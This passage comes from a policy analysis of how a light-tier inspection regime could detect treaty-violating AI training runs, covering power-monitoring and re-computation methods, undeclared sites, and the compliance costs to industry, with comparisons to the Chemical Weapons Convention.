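*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap, who co-wrote the Pause Button paper, and Barten, who co-wrote the conditional treaty, also leaves commercial friction out of its model regime. The lack of attention to cost in these three papers therefore partly reflects the interests of a small circle of people who want a treaty, and is weak evidence that the cost would be small.

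## Could a lightly checked tier still catch a violation?

Wherever governments draw the line for close monitoring, some sites below it will hold enough chips to break the treaty within a year or so. Light checks on those sites are useful if they deter owners from trying. The chance of detection has to be high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, and detection has to come early enough for other governments to stop the training run, or at least to respond before anyone relies on the finished model.

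### The arithmetic of occasional visits

Let f be the chance that inspectors check a site in a given year, and d the chance that a check finds a violation if there is one. Over t years,

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f × d)ᵗ

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant making unlisted organic chemicals has about a 3% chance of being inspected each year. If inspectors visited data centres at that rate, and each visit had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, they would have a 4% chance of catching a site that breaks the rules within three years. Reaching a 50% chance would take 46 years. A remote check that covered every site every year, with the same 50% chance of detecting a violation, would have an 88% chance of catching the site within three years.

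Suppose a government gains G if it cheats unnoticed and loses P if inspectors catch it. Cheating has a negative expected payoff only if the chance of detection exceeds G ÷ (G + P). The penalty therefore has to be about 22 times the gain if the chance of detection is 4%, but only about a seventh of the gain if it is 88%.

The formula assumes that each check is independent, but an owner who has found a way to fool a meter will probably fool it every year. If half of all cheats can do this and the meter always catches the other half, the chance of detection stays at 50% no matter how many years the checks continue.

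Visits are also less likely to catch a training run than the 4% implies, because the formula assumes a violation lasts. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes only five weeks on 10,000 H100s, and with a 3% yearly chance of a visit, the chance that inspectors arrive during it is about one in 350. Afterwards the chips go back to serving customers and the owner can keep the model on a portable drive, so later inspectors can check only the records.

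The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, aims to notice within a month if a bomb's worth of separated plutonium goes missing, because a state could turn it into a weapon within weeks. An AI inspectorate with a similar deadline would need checks that run all the time or leave records the owner cannot alter.

Frequent checks bring false alarms. A check that wrongly flags 1% of honest sites each year would produce 100 false alarms across 10,000 sites. If ten of those sites were cheating and the check caught half of them, five of the 105 alarms would be real. Visiting every flagged site would take half as many visits as the chemical inspectorate makes in a year, and governments would soon dismiss the alarms.

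### Six cheap checks

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates how ready each kind of check was in April 2026. "Near-term" checks need engineering but no new research, while those that "need R&D" are plausible in theory but have no working prototype.

| Check | What inspectors collect | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | each chip's identity, owner and site, from factory to scrapping | chips that have gone missing | near-term |
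| Location check | the time a chip takes to answer a coded message | that the chip is within a certain distance | near-term |
| Customer identity check | who rents chips, and for how many hours | customers approaching a limit | near-term |
| Power monitoring | electricity use over time | the size of a site, and perhaps the kind of work | usable now for size, near-term for the kind of work |
| Records signed by the chip | the chip's own account of its work | how much the chip computed, and on what | needs R&D |
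| Sampled re-computation | logs and saved copies of a model | whether declared work happened as described | needs R&D |

The first three establish who has the chips. A register would work like nuclear plants' uranium accounts, and inspectors could test it by sampling. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing, an inspector who checked 300 random serial numbers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Manufacturers could also identify a chip by tiny physical differences that nobody can copy, but that method needs more research.

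A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the answer comes back in ten milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer unless the chip's secret key has leaked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

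Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 8.4 million H100-hours at a third of the chip's rated speed, so a provider could raise a warning when a customer reached a tenth of that. For agreements between states, though, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives workload size a low rating as evidence, because there is in effect one customer, who can split a large job into harmless-looking pieces. Customer checks are therefore much better at catching a company than a government.

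### Telling training from inference

None of those checks shows what the chips are doing, but training leaves a physical trace. Unlike inference, each training step ends by updating the model's parameters. Updating depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so a chip's power draw dips briefly. In a large cluster, all the chips also slow down together about once a second to exchange results.

Several studies have tried to detect these patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, including those for power draw, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the cables that power one H200. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter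 for a whole data centre.

The other methods learn what training looks like, but the method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learns only what the owner's declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else.

| Study | Tested on | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98% accuracy overall, with 3% false positives | 43–87% in the hardest cases |
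| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | 1,610 five-second recordings of one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% in the hardest case, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October | simulated data centres | at least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | at least 87% caught within a day, with 0.1% false alarms |
| Kimpson, November | 23 hours of recordings of one chip | at least 99.9% of five-second windows | all 188 hidden episodes |

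These odds are far better than those of a one-day visit. In the simulations, only an extremely irregular training schedule evaded the meter. When Kimpson and colleagues tried that schedule in small real training runs, it took 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. A five-week run would then take 10 to 18 weeks, giving the meter many more days to catch it. The meter can be simple, since two readings a second are enough.

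False alarms are a bigger problem. A 3% error rate means about 300 mistakes in every 10,000 workloads that involve no training. Even a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per site per day would produce ten a day across 10,000 sites, or 3,650 a year. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held, it would raise about 1,000 a year for every chip, though a single alarm is too little data for a firm estimate. Inspectors could ignore alarms from lone chips, because a forbidden run involves thousands of chips at once, but nobody has yet tested the method at that scale.

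The classifiers also often perform badly on new recordings or different chips. Kimpson tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of chip. One, trained to recognise disguised training, classed every recording of a model processing users' prompts as training. The other mostly classed these recordings correctly but missed a training run that shared the chip with ordinary inference. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, accuracy stayed above 90% between types of data-centre chip, but often fell below 50% when classifiers trained on consumer cards were used on data-centre chips.

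Kimpson's approach avoids this problem by recording each site's own declared work, but the owner controls what the chip runs while inspectors make the recording. If the recording leaves out some of the owner's lawful work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the error is obvious. If the owner slips some training into the recording, the monitor can stop detecting training without any outward sign. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recording completely hid a later training run. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several days and regularly test the monitor with known training. Chips would have to run that training while the inspectors watched, which is more attention than a light tier usually gets.

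These studies cover only part of what a treaty would need. Kimpson's model has 168 million parameters, a few hundred times fewer than a 70-billion-parameter model. Rahman and Tajdari's categories of training run don't include reinforcement learning, in which much of the computation is inference. Many sites in a light tier would also train models lawfully. A shopping platform that retrains its recommender every night, for example, would set off a training detector each time.

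A detector can still help in a lightly checked tier if inspectors use it to measure how long a site spends training. Suppose it shows that a site with 20,000 H100s trained for 40 hours in a month. Even at full rated speed with 16-bit numbers, the site cannot have performed more than 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in that time. This would clear the site under a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, as long as the owner had not trained the same model in other months, but not under a ceiling of 10²⁴.

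### Measuring how much a site computes

Power use could in principle reveal total computing, since every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed, all of which the owner controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, to calculate how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss. They express that hidden work as a share of what the machine could do at full speed on its declared type of work.

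In the worst case the share was 1.16, so the meter could not rule out more hidden work than the whole machine was supposed to be able to do. This is possible because hidden work can use numbers with fewer bits, which chips process faster. This bound may overstate what an owner could really do, but a schedule that used the same energy as honest work still hid a share of at least 0.41. If a share of 0.41 also applied to a site with 10,000 H100s, its owner could hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four weeks.

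The bound fell to 0.059 under the tightest conditions, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work and measure its energy use. At the same site, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take at least six and a half months, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP about three weeks. Power monitoring is therefore much more useful for enforcing a high ceiling than a low one, and it depends heavily on re-computation, another check in the table.

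*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network monitor on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The monitor would store hashes of the traffic, which are short codes that change if any of the data changes. A separate cluster that the inspectors trust could later replay the recorded inputs and check that they lead to the recorded outputs. The design makes it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network, but it does not directly stop anyone from training one or cover hidden communication devices. It also would not stop an employee from carrying the model out on a drive. Monitors on the links between chips would capture more of the computation, but Baker and colleagues list the analysis of that data as an unsolved problem.

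### Signed records and re-computation

The most informative evidence would come from the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that issue three kinds of signed certificates. The simplest would record how much the chip had computed, the next would record the type of work, and the most detailed would verify properties of the model or its training data.

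Some chips already have features that could help catch a violation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 has counters for FLOP, memory use and traffic, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can access them. The chip also has a protected mode that can sign a statement about the software it is running. That mode did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, so it excluded the training runs that matter most.

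Putting a trustworthy meter on the chip would take leading manufacturers an estimated 18 months to four years, and the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in 2027, inspectors could start relying on such meters between 2032 and 2035. The meter seems to need little extra hardware. One design scatters 10,000 security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100.

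Sampled re-computation requires less of the chip. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with hashes of the data it used. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next on computers they trust, and compare the results. The odds of detection are calculated the same way as for serial numbers. If the developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, inspectors who repeated 300 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified interval.

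*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides training and inference into small blocks that inspectors can repeat independently and share among many machines. Repeated calculations rarely match exactly, because different hardware and software round numbers differently. For inference, *DiFR* (2025) deals with this by scoring each word or piece of a word that a model produced and checking whether the scores fall within the range that honest providers get on different equipment.

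A match is only limited evidence of compliance. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that some methods show only that a text is consistent with the declared model, and others only that a provider's answers resemble the model's on average. More importantly, inspectors can repeat only the work that the owner has logged, and a hidden run has no log. Re-computation catches a hidden run indirectly, by establishing how much time and energy the declared work needed, so that less of both is left unexplained.

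### Sites that nobody declared

All of this applies only to sites that inspectors know about. A government planning to cheat will choose a declared site or a hidden one, depending on where it is less likely to be caught. If inspectors catch 88% of violations at declared sites and 10% at hidden ones, the treaty's detection rate is close to 10%, and raising the 88% to 99% would change it very little.

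Satellites become unreliable at detecting sites below about 10 MW. That figure comes from a test, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, in which a program by Joshua Clymer found every larger site in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner tries to conceal it. They estimate that roughly a million chips cannot be traced to an owner, which sets a loose upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

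Electricity companies might help catch a violation, since data centres draw a steady load day and night while most businesses use less power when they close. But a 0.1 MW data centre is one of millions of customers of similar size.

Treaties have often depended on people to reveal what inspectors missed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found violations. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme. A hidden data centre needs engineers, builders and a power supply, so some people would know about it, though fewer would know about a smaller site.

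A light tier can make hidden sites easier to prosecute, even if it does not make them easier to find. If registering a small cluster is very easy for an honest owner, an unregistered one is suspicious. The treaty can make possession of unregistered chips a violation, so that inspectors who find them do not have to prove what they computed. If governments track every new chip from the factory, hidden clusters can only be built from chips that went missing before the treaty began. Those chips will fall behind newer ones, although better algorithms will partly make up for it.

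### When to look more closely

Most alarms will be mistakes, so an alarm should lead to questions before accusations. Kimpson compares the monitor's alarms to anomalies in nuclear safeguards, which start an investigation but do not establish a violation. An owner may have made an error or had a good reason to change the workload. A treaty could set out the steps in advance, as in this illustration:

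| What inspectors notice | What happens next | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The register, location checks and power readings disagree, or alarms persist across many chips | The owner must explain | 3 days |
| The explanation does not fit the data | The owner hands over logs, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work | 4 days |
| The logs do not match, the owner refuses, or someone has broken a meter's seal | Inspectors visit the site | 3 days |
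| The visit finds a violation or cannot settle the question | Continuous monitoring begins, or the chips go off until it can | at once |

The whole procedure takes ten days, long enough for a large site to finish a forbidden run. At a third of rated speed, 35,000 H100s could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, and 3,500 could complete 10²⁴. Sites near those sizes could not stay in the light tier unless inspectors moved faster. With 10,000 H100s and a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, a forbidden run would take about 35 days, so inspectors would have 25 days to spare if the monitor detected it on the run's first day.

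A site should move from the light tier to closer checking, even without any suspicion of a violation, when it grows past the capacity threshold or when its owner joins it to another site by a fast network. The chemical regime works this way when a plant's yearly tonnage passes the inspection threshold.

The chemical regime also shows the risk of leaving escalation to diplomats. According to Wasil and colleagues, a challenge inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice and the inspected state cannot refuse it, yet no member requested one in 2023 or 2024. Requesting one means publicly accusing another government, perhaps on the basis of secret intelligence. Automatic triggers would spare governments from making that accusation, at least for declared sites.

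Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty could treat an owner's refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the refusal concealed. The response to a confirmed violation is a political question. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA can only report a state to the UN Security Council, which decides on sanctions. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI compute, can each veto sanctions.

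### Does a light tier need trusted hardware?

An optimist can argue that light checks on computing would be stronger than those on chemical plants. Chemical inspectors see a typical light-tier plant for one day every few decades, while a power meter takes readings all day. Power readings reveal little about a model or its data, so owners have less reason to object. Combining checks also helps, since two independent checks that each miss half of all violations would together miss only a quarter. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks, and three of them (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) require no new hardware.

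The opposing argument is that most of these measurements come from equipment the cheat controls. An owner who runs the software that reads a chip's counters can report invented figures or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that no classifier, however improved, can detect this. Protected modes on ordinary processors have also failed repeatedly. Researchers have broken Intel's SGX, for example, in several ways. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the current protections on AI chips are unlikely to withstand every state. Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the six layers, but they expect that owners could get around the on-chip and external devices until research makes substantial progress.

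Specifying who is cheating resolves much of this disagreement. If a company rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider controls the counters, so Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would work roughly as tested, and providers could use it now. A government that controls its cloud companies also controls the counters, so the built-in readings are of little use against it without hardware that both sides trust. A treaty between rival states has to assume that a government may cheat.

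External meters fall between the two cases. Inspectors can own them, and the chip owner cannot change the readings through software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which requires that tampering leave a visible trace but not that it be impossible. A broken seal would then trigger a visit from inspectors.

Someone still has to install the meters and check that no cable bypasses them. At the pace of the OPCW's 200 industry visits a year, inspectors would need five to ten years to do this at the one or two thousand AI sites that probably exceed 750 H100-equivalents, and a century or more for the tens of thousands of clusters above the 16-chip line in MIRI's draft. Owners could install sealed meters themselves much sooner, but inspectors would then have to trust the owners about the wiring.

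## What would tiers cost the computing industry?

Data-centre owners would pay for part of the checking, whether they installed sealed meters or hosted the inspectors who did. Chemical companies faced the same prospect in 1993, when governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated the cost to American industry in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). Its figures are forecasts, supported by a few trial inspections, because the treaty had not yet taken effect.

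### What chemical plants expected to pay

Large chemical companies did not expect the reports to cost them much. One manufacturer with about 50,000 employees already had some 1,700 people spending most of their time supplying data to regulators. Smaller firms had more to fear, especially custom manufacturers, which make short batches to order and often have fewer than 100 employees. These firms can rarely predict what they will make next year, but they would have to report any significant change to their declared plans five days in advance. Small firms were also hard to reach. When the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on their new duties, only 110 took part.

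Companies could not reuse their environmental reports, because those covered different chemicals and were due later. US law also did not let officials pass them to an international organisation.

The company that hosted the first American trial inspection, in 1989, spent 100 hours preparing for it, at a cost of $10,000. Industry representatives doubted that this figure was realistic, because real inspections would involve foreign inspectors and different procedures. The Department of Defense put the cost at $200,000 to $500,000 for large, complex sites with secret work, such as making materials for stealth aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this estimate might be too high, since a plant buys covers for its equipment only once and gets better at hosting visits with practice.

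The government did not set up a fund to help, so companies had to absorb these costs or pass them on to customers. Defence contractors expected the government to reimburse them, which would have put competitors without defence contracts at a disadvantage.

### Why chemical companies backed the treaty

The Office of Technology Assessment dates the US Chemical Manufacturers Association's support for a chemical weapons ban to 1978, earlier than Bernauer's account of industry interest would suggest. The association's members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They had learned from the public outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in the Vietnam War how much military work could damage their image. They also thought they would get better rules by helping to write them. Later, they hoped the treaty would lead member countries to relax export controls on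 each other.

In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts urged negotiators to allow random inspections of every plant capable of making warfare agents or their precursors. The plants already covered were mostly in Western countries, so a wider regime would spread the burden more evenly. Each plant would also have a low chance of being inspected. Negotiators accepted part of the proposal. The US government helped narrow the proposal because it worried about inspectors entering sensitive military sites.

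Some Americans still opposed the treaty on business grounds. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the record of an April 1997 hearing, one speaker called the treaty "dangerously flawed" and warned that foreign competitors could use its inspections for industrial espionage. Drug makers had similar fears about proposed checks under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2000 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported their concerns about trade secrets, inspection costs and damage to their reputations.

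AI companies have less reason to support a ban than the chemical companies had. Training more capable models is central to their business, so a ceiling on training would reduce their sales as well as add paperwork. A treaty that only required reports would put them in a position closer to that of the chemical companies.

### How plants kept their secrets

A visitor to a chemical plant can read the temperature and pressure of a process from an instrument panel, and may learn a supplier's name from a container label. In a 1992 survey that the Office of Technology Assessment cites, eight of 11 chemical companies reported attempts to steal their business secrets. Six of the incidents cost $86 million in total. The average, $14 million, was about 1,400 times the cost of preparing for the trial inspection. The sample is small, and companies that had suffered a theft were probably more likely to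 reply.

The Convention protects secrets through managed access, which means limited entry on agreed terms. During the first inspection of a Schedule 2 plant, the plant's owners help their government and the OPCW negotiate a facility agreement that specifies which areas inspectors may enter, where they may take samples and which records they may read. If a process uses a secret catalyst, managers can offer samples of the raw material and the finished product but not of the mixture in between. They can also cover sensitive equipment. If they refuse a request, they have to satisfy the inspectors another way, such as by showing them more records.

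The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections might add only marginally to the risk of espionage, because spies had many other methods. Current or former employees were involved in 37% of the chemical incidents in the survey. Small specialist firms had the most to lose, since some depended on knowing how to run a single process better than anyone else.

### Reports and customer checks

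The paperwork for AI chips looks cheap by the US government's estimates. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, that the rule would add 800 submissions. It allowed 29.6 minutes for each licence application and 1.5 hours for each filing under a licence exception. Even if every submission took 1.5 hours, the total would be 1,200 hours, or $180,000 at $150 an hour.

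The rule also had tiers with light requirements. A buyer in one of 18 allied countries and territories signed a single certificate, which the seller had to send to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips totaling 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Sellers using the low-volume exception had to send in a certificate within 30 days of shipping and give advance notice of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

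Those hours cover filling in the forms, but gathering the information can take much longer. Under the November 2026 rule, a chip exporter has to find out whether a foreign data centre's customers have Chinese owners. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. The data centre therefore does most of the checking, and its customers have to disclose their owners. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That separation would make it harder to move work to idle chips.

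Even companies that only house other people's servers now have to know how those servers are used. An advisory on Mondaq recommends that they learn who owns the accelerators in their buildings, who uses them and for what. Most US export controls impose strict liability, so a company can be penalized for a violation it didn't know about. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of about $370,000 and twice the value of the transaction. For an unlicensed shipment of 750 H100s at 2025 prices, the maximum would be about $47 million, which explains why companies spend far more on checks than the official hours suggest.

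### Delayed and lost sales

The Diffusion Rule's limits on sales would have cost the industry far more than its paperwork. For most countries outside the group of close allies, BIS would have presumed approval of licences only up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, and refused licences beyond that cap. The cap equals about 50,000 H100s, which are worth about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices and have a sixth of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. A country could have doubled its cap by giving the US government assurances. Licences for these chips would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four, so a company building a data centre in stages would have had to apply repeatedly.

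Delays are expensive even when officials eventually approve the sale. Suppose a licence for 10,000 H100s takes three months, the chips lose a fifth of their value each year, and the money tied up in them costs 10% a year. The delay then costs about $23 million. The seller can avoid this cost by shipping the chips to someone else, but the original buyer then has no chips for its building.

The November 2026 rule creates similar costs. Holland & Knight says it will immediately disrupt some chip designers in countries such as Israel that BIS has not already approved by another route, because they cannot qualify for "authorized" status. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the public comment period, which ends on 19 January, to challenge the threshold and the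 way BIS adds up linked sites.

Governments can also attach financial conditions to approval. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* reports that the United Arab Emirates had to invest a dollar in US infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own projects, under a deal for Nvidia and Cerebras chips. The article argues that such terms encourage buyers to look for other suppliers, in which case chipmakers would lose future sales too.

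### Every owner or only the largest sites

A light tier for computing could require a yearly report from everyone who owns an accelerator, or it could cover only the largest sites and ask more of them. The comparison below estimates what each would cost the owners. It rests on these assumptions:

- There are 100,000 owners. This is a guess, based on dividing the 3.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to smaller and unidentified owners into holdings of 34 each.
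- There are 350 large sites, which average 40,000 H100-equivalents. They report every month and host one visit a year.
- A report takes between 1.5 hours, as in the US estimate, and 40 hours, if the owner also has to count chips and check customers. Staff time costs $150 an hour.
- A visit costs between $27,000 and $1.2 million. These are the 1989 trial and the Pentagon's highest estimate, roughly adjusted to today's prices.

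| | Every owner reports yearly | Largest sites report monthly and host a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Number covered | 100,000 owners | 350 sites |
| Cost for each | $225 to $6,000 | $30,000 to $1.3 million |
| Highest cost as a share of the hardware's value | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Total per year | $23 million to $600 million | $10 million to $450 million |

Either total would be less than 0.1% of the $1 trillion that Epoch AI expects the industry to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026. The totals overlap too much to choose between the two schemes on cost alone, but different people would pay. Under universal reporting, small owners would pay nearly all of the bill although they hold only about a sixth of the world's AI compute. Relative to the value of their hardware, they would pay about six times as much as the large sites. A firm with one eight-chip server could spend 2.4% of the server's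 value on its report each year.

Exempting anyone with fewer than 100 H100-equivalents would remove most of this burden. Inspectors would then no longer track small clusters that an owner might later combine, although a register kept by chip manufacturers could supply some of the missing information.

Delays and leaks could easily cost more than either scheme. The three-month delay to one order of 10,000 chips costs as much as 100,000 owners would pay under the cheapest version of universal reporting.

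### What a visit to a data centre could reveal

An inspector who only counts the chips in a data centre learns few valuable secrets, because there is little to see beyond racks and cables. Checking what the chips have been doing could expose more, since inspectors might need training records that show a model's size, its design and the methods its developer used. A cloud company's records can also reveal what its customers are doing, including hospitals and banks that rent computing power but have no say in the treaty.

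A stolen AI model is also easier to use than a stolen chemical process. A competitor who learns a cheaper way to make a pesticide still has to build a plant, while someone who copies a finished model can run it the same day on rented chips. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $17 million. If that run took the same share of research spending as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's final runs in 2024, the rest of the research cost about $160 million more. The thief would avoid both costs. Inspectors would not normally need a copy of the model, but checks that repeat part of the training use saved copies.

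Inspectors also need technical expertise that is in demand elsewhere. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and the nuclear inspectorate at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who left to work for an AI developer would take along what they had learned about its competitors.

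War on the Rocks argues that this conflict between assurance and secrecy is worse for AI than for earlier weapons. It cites the 1963 negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests.

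Software that helps inspectors detect a forbidden run also helps them learn other things from the same records. A series of brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing capacity is. Governments also have to consider what a rival might learn from stored records using software available in ten years. If inspectors collect less data, they are less certain about compliance, and domestic opponents can use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

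War on the Rocks proposes a condition it calls "filterability", under which the inspected party could verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A chemical company can do much of this in person, because its staff escort the inspectors and decide which equipment to cover. But covering equipment does not limit what someone may later work out from a data file.

The problem is smaller for a light tier because its checks need less detail. A yearly report that gives capacity only in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, reveals almost nothing about a developer's methods. The Convention already uses broad ranges for the output of plants that make unlisted chemicals. Monthly training hours would be much more useful to inspectors, but a rival could use them to tell when a developer had started a major run, perhaps months before the model's release. Developers therefore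 have reason to prefer vague, infrequent reports, which also make cheating easier.

### Would companies accept light duties?

Companies might welcome light duties if the alternative is to wait for licences. The chemical industry made a similar choice when it supported routine inspections, partly because it expected them to reduce the number of challenge inspections, which imply an accusation. The November 2026 rule lets exporters send chips to American-owned buyers in five countries without a licence if they report every month. A company with a large order would rather spend a few hours on reporting than wait three months for a licence.

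Industry protested against the Diffusion Rule even though it offered simple paperwork to allies and small buyers. Companies seem to judge a rule by its strictest tier, especially if they expect to grow into that tier. The Commerce Department later called the Diffusion Rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware. In March 2026 the department was nevertheless considering a plan with a similar structure, including a simplified process for orders of up to 1,000 chips. Holland & Knight notes that the November rule abolished the low-volume exception and a scheme for approving data centres in advance, so companies that had planned around these lighter routes lost them.

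Companies also worry that reporting requirements will lead to stricter rules. Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend of expanding US controls on advanced computing since October 2022, despite some reversals. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to say its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, whereas the new rule places duties on data-centre operators abroad. Once a government has a list of owners, it can regulate them more easily, regardless of what it promised when it collected the list.

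The chemical treaty gives some reassurance on this point. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment noted that members might ban exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members five years after the treaty took effect, but these exports still need only an end-use certificate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that the Convention's 1997 procedures largely still hold, and they attribute this to how little chemical weapons have changed. But they expect AI inspection procedures to need constant revision, because the technology changes every six to 24 months.

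An AI treaty aimed at a fixed capability would also have to lower its thresholds as algorithms improved, so it would cover smaller companies over time even if governments added no new duties. Governments could publish the timetable for those reductions when they sign and require a separate vote for any new duty. The timetable would let companies plan for the tighter rules, but it would also be visible to anyone planning to cheat.
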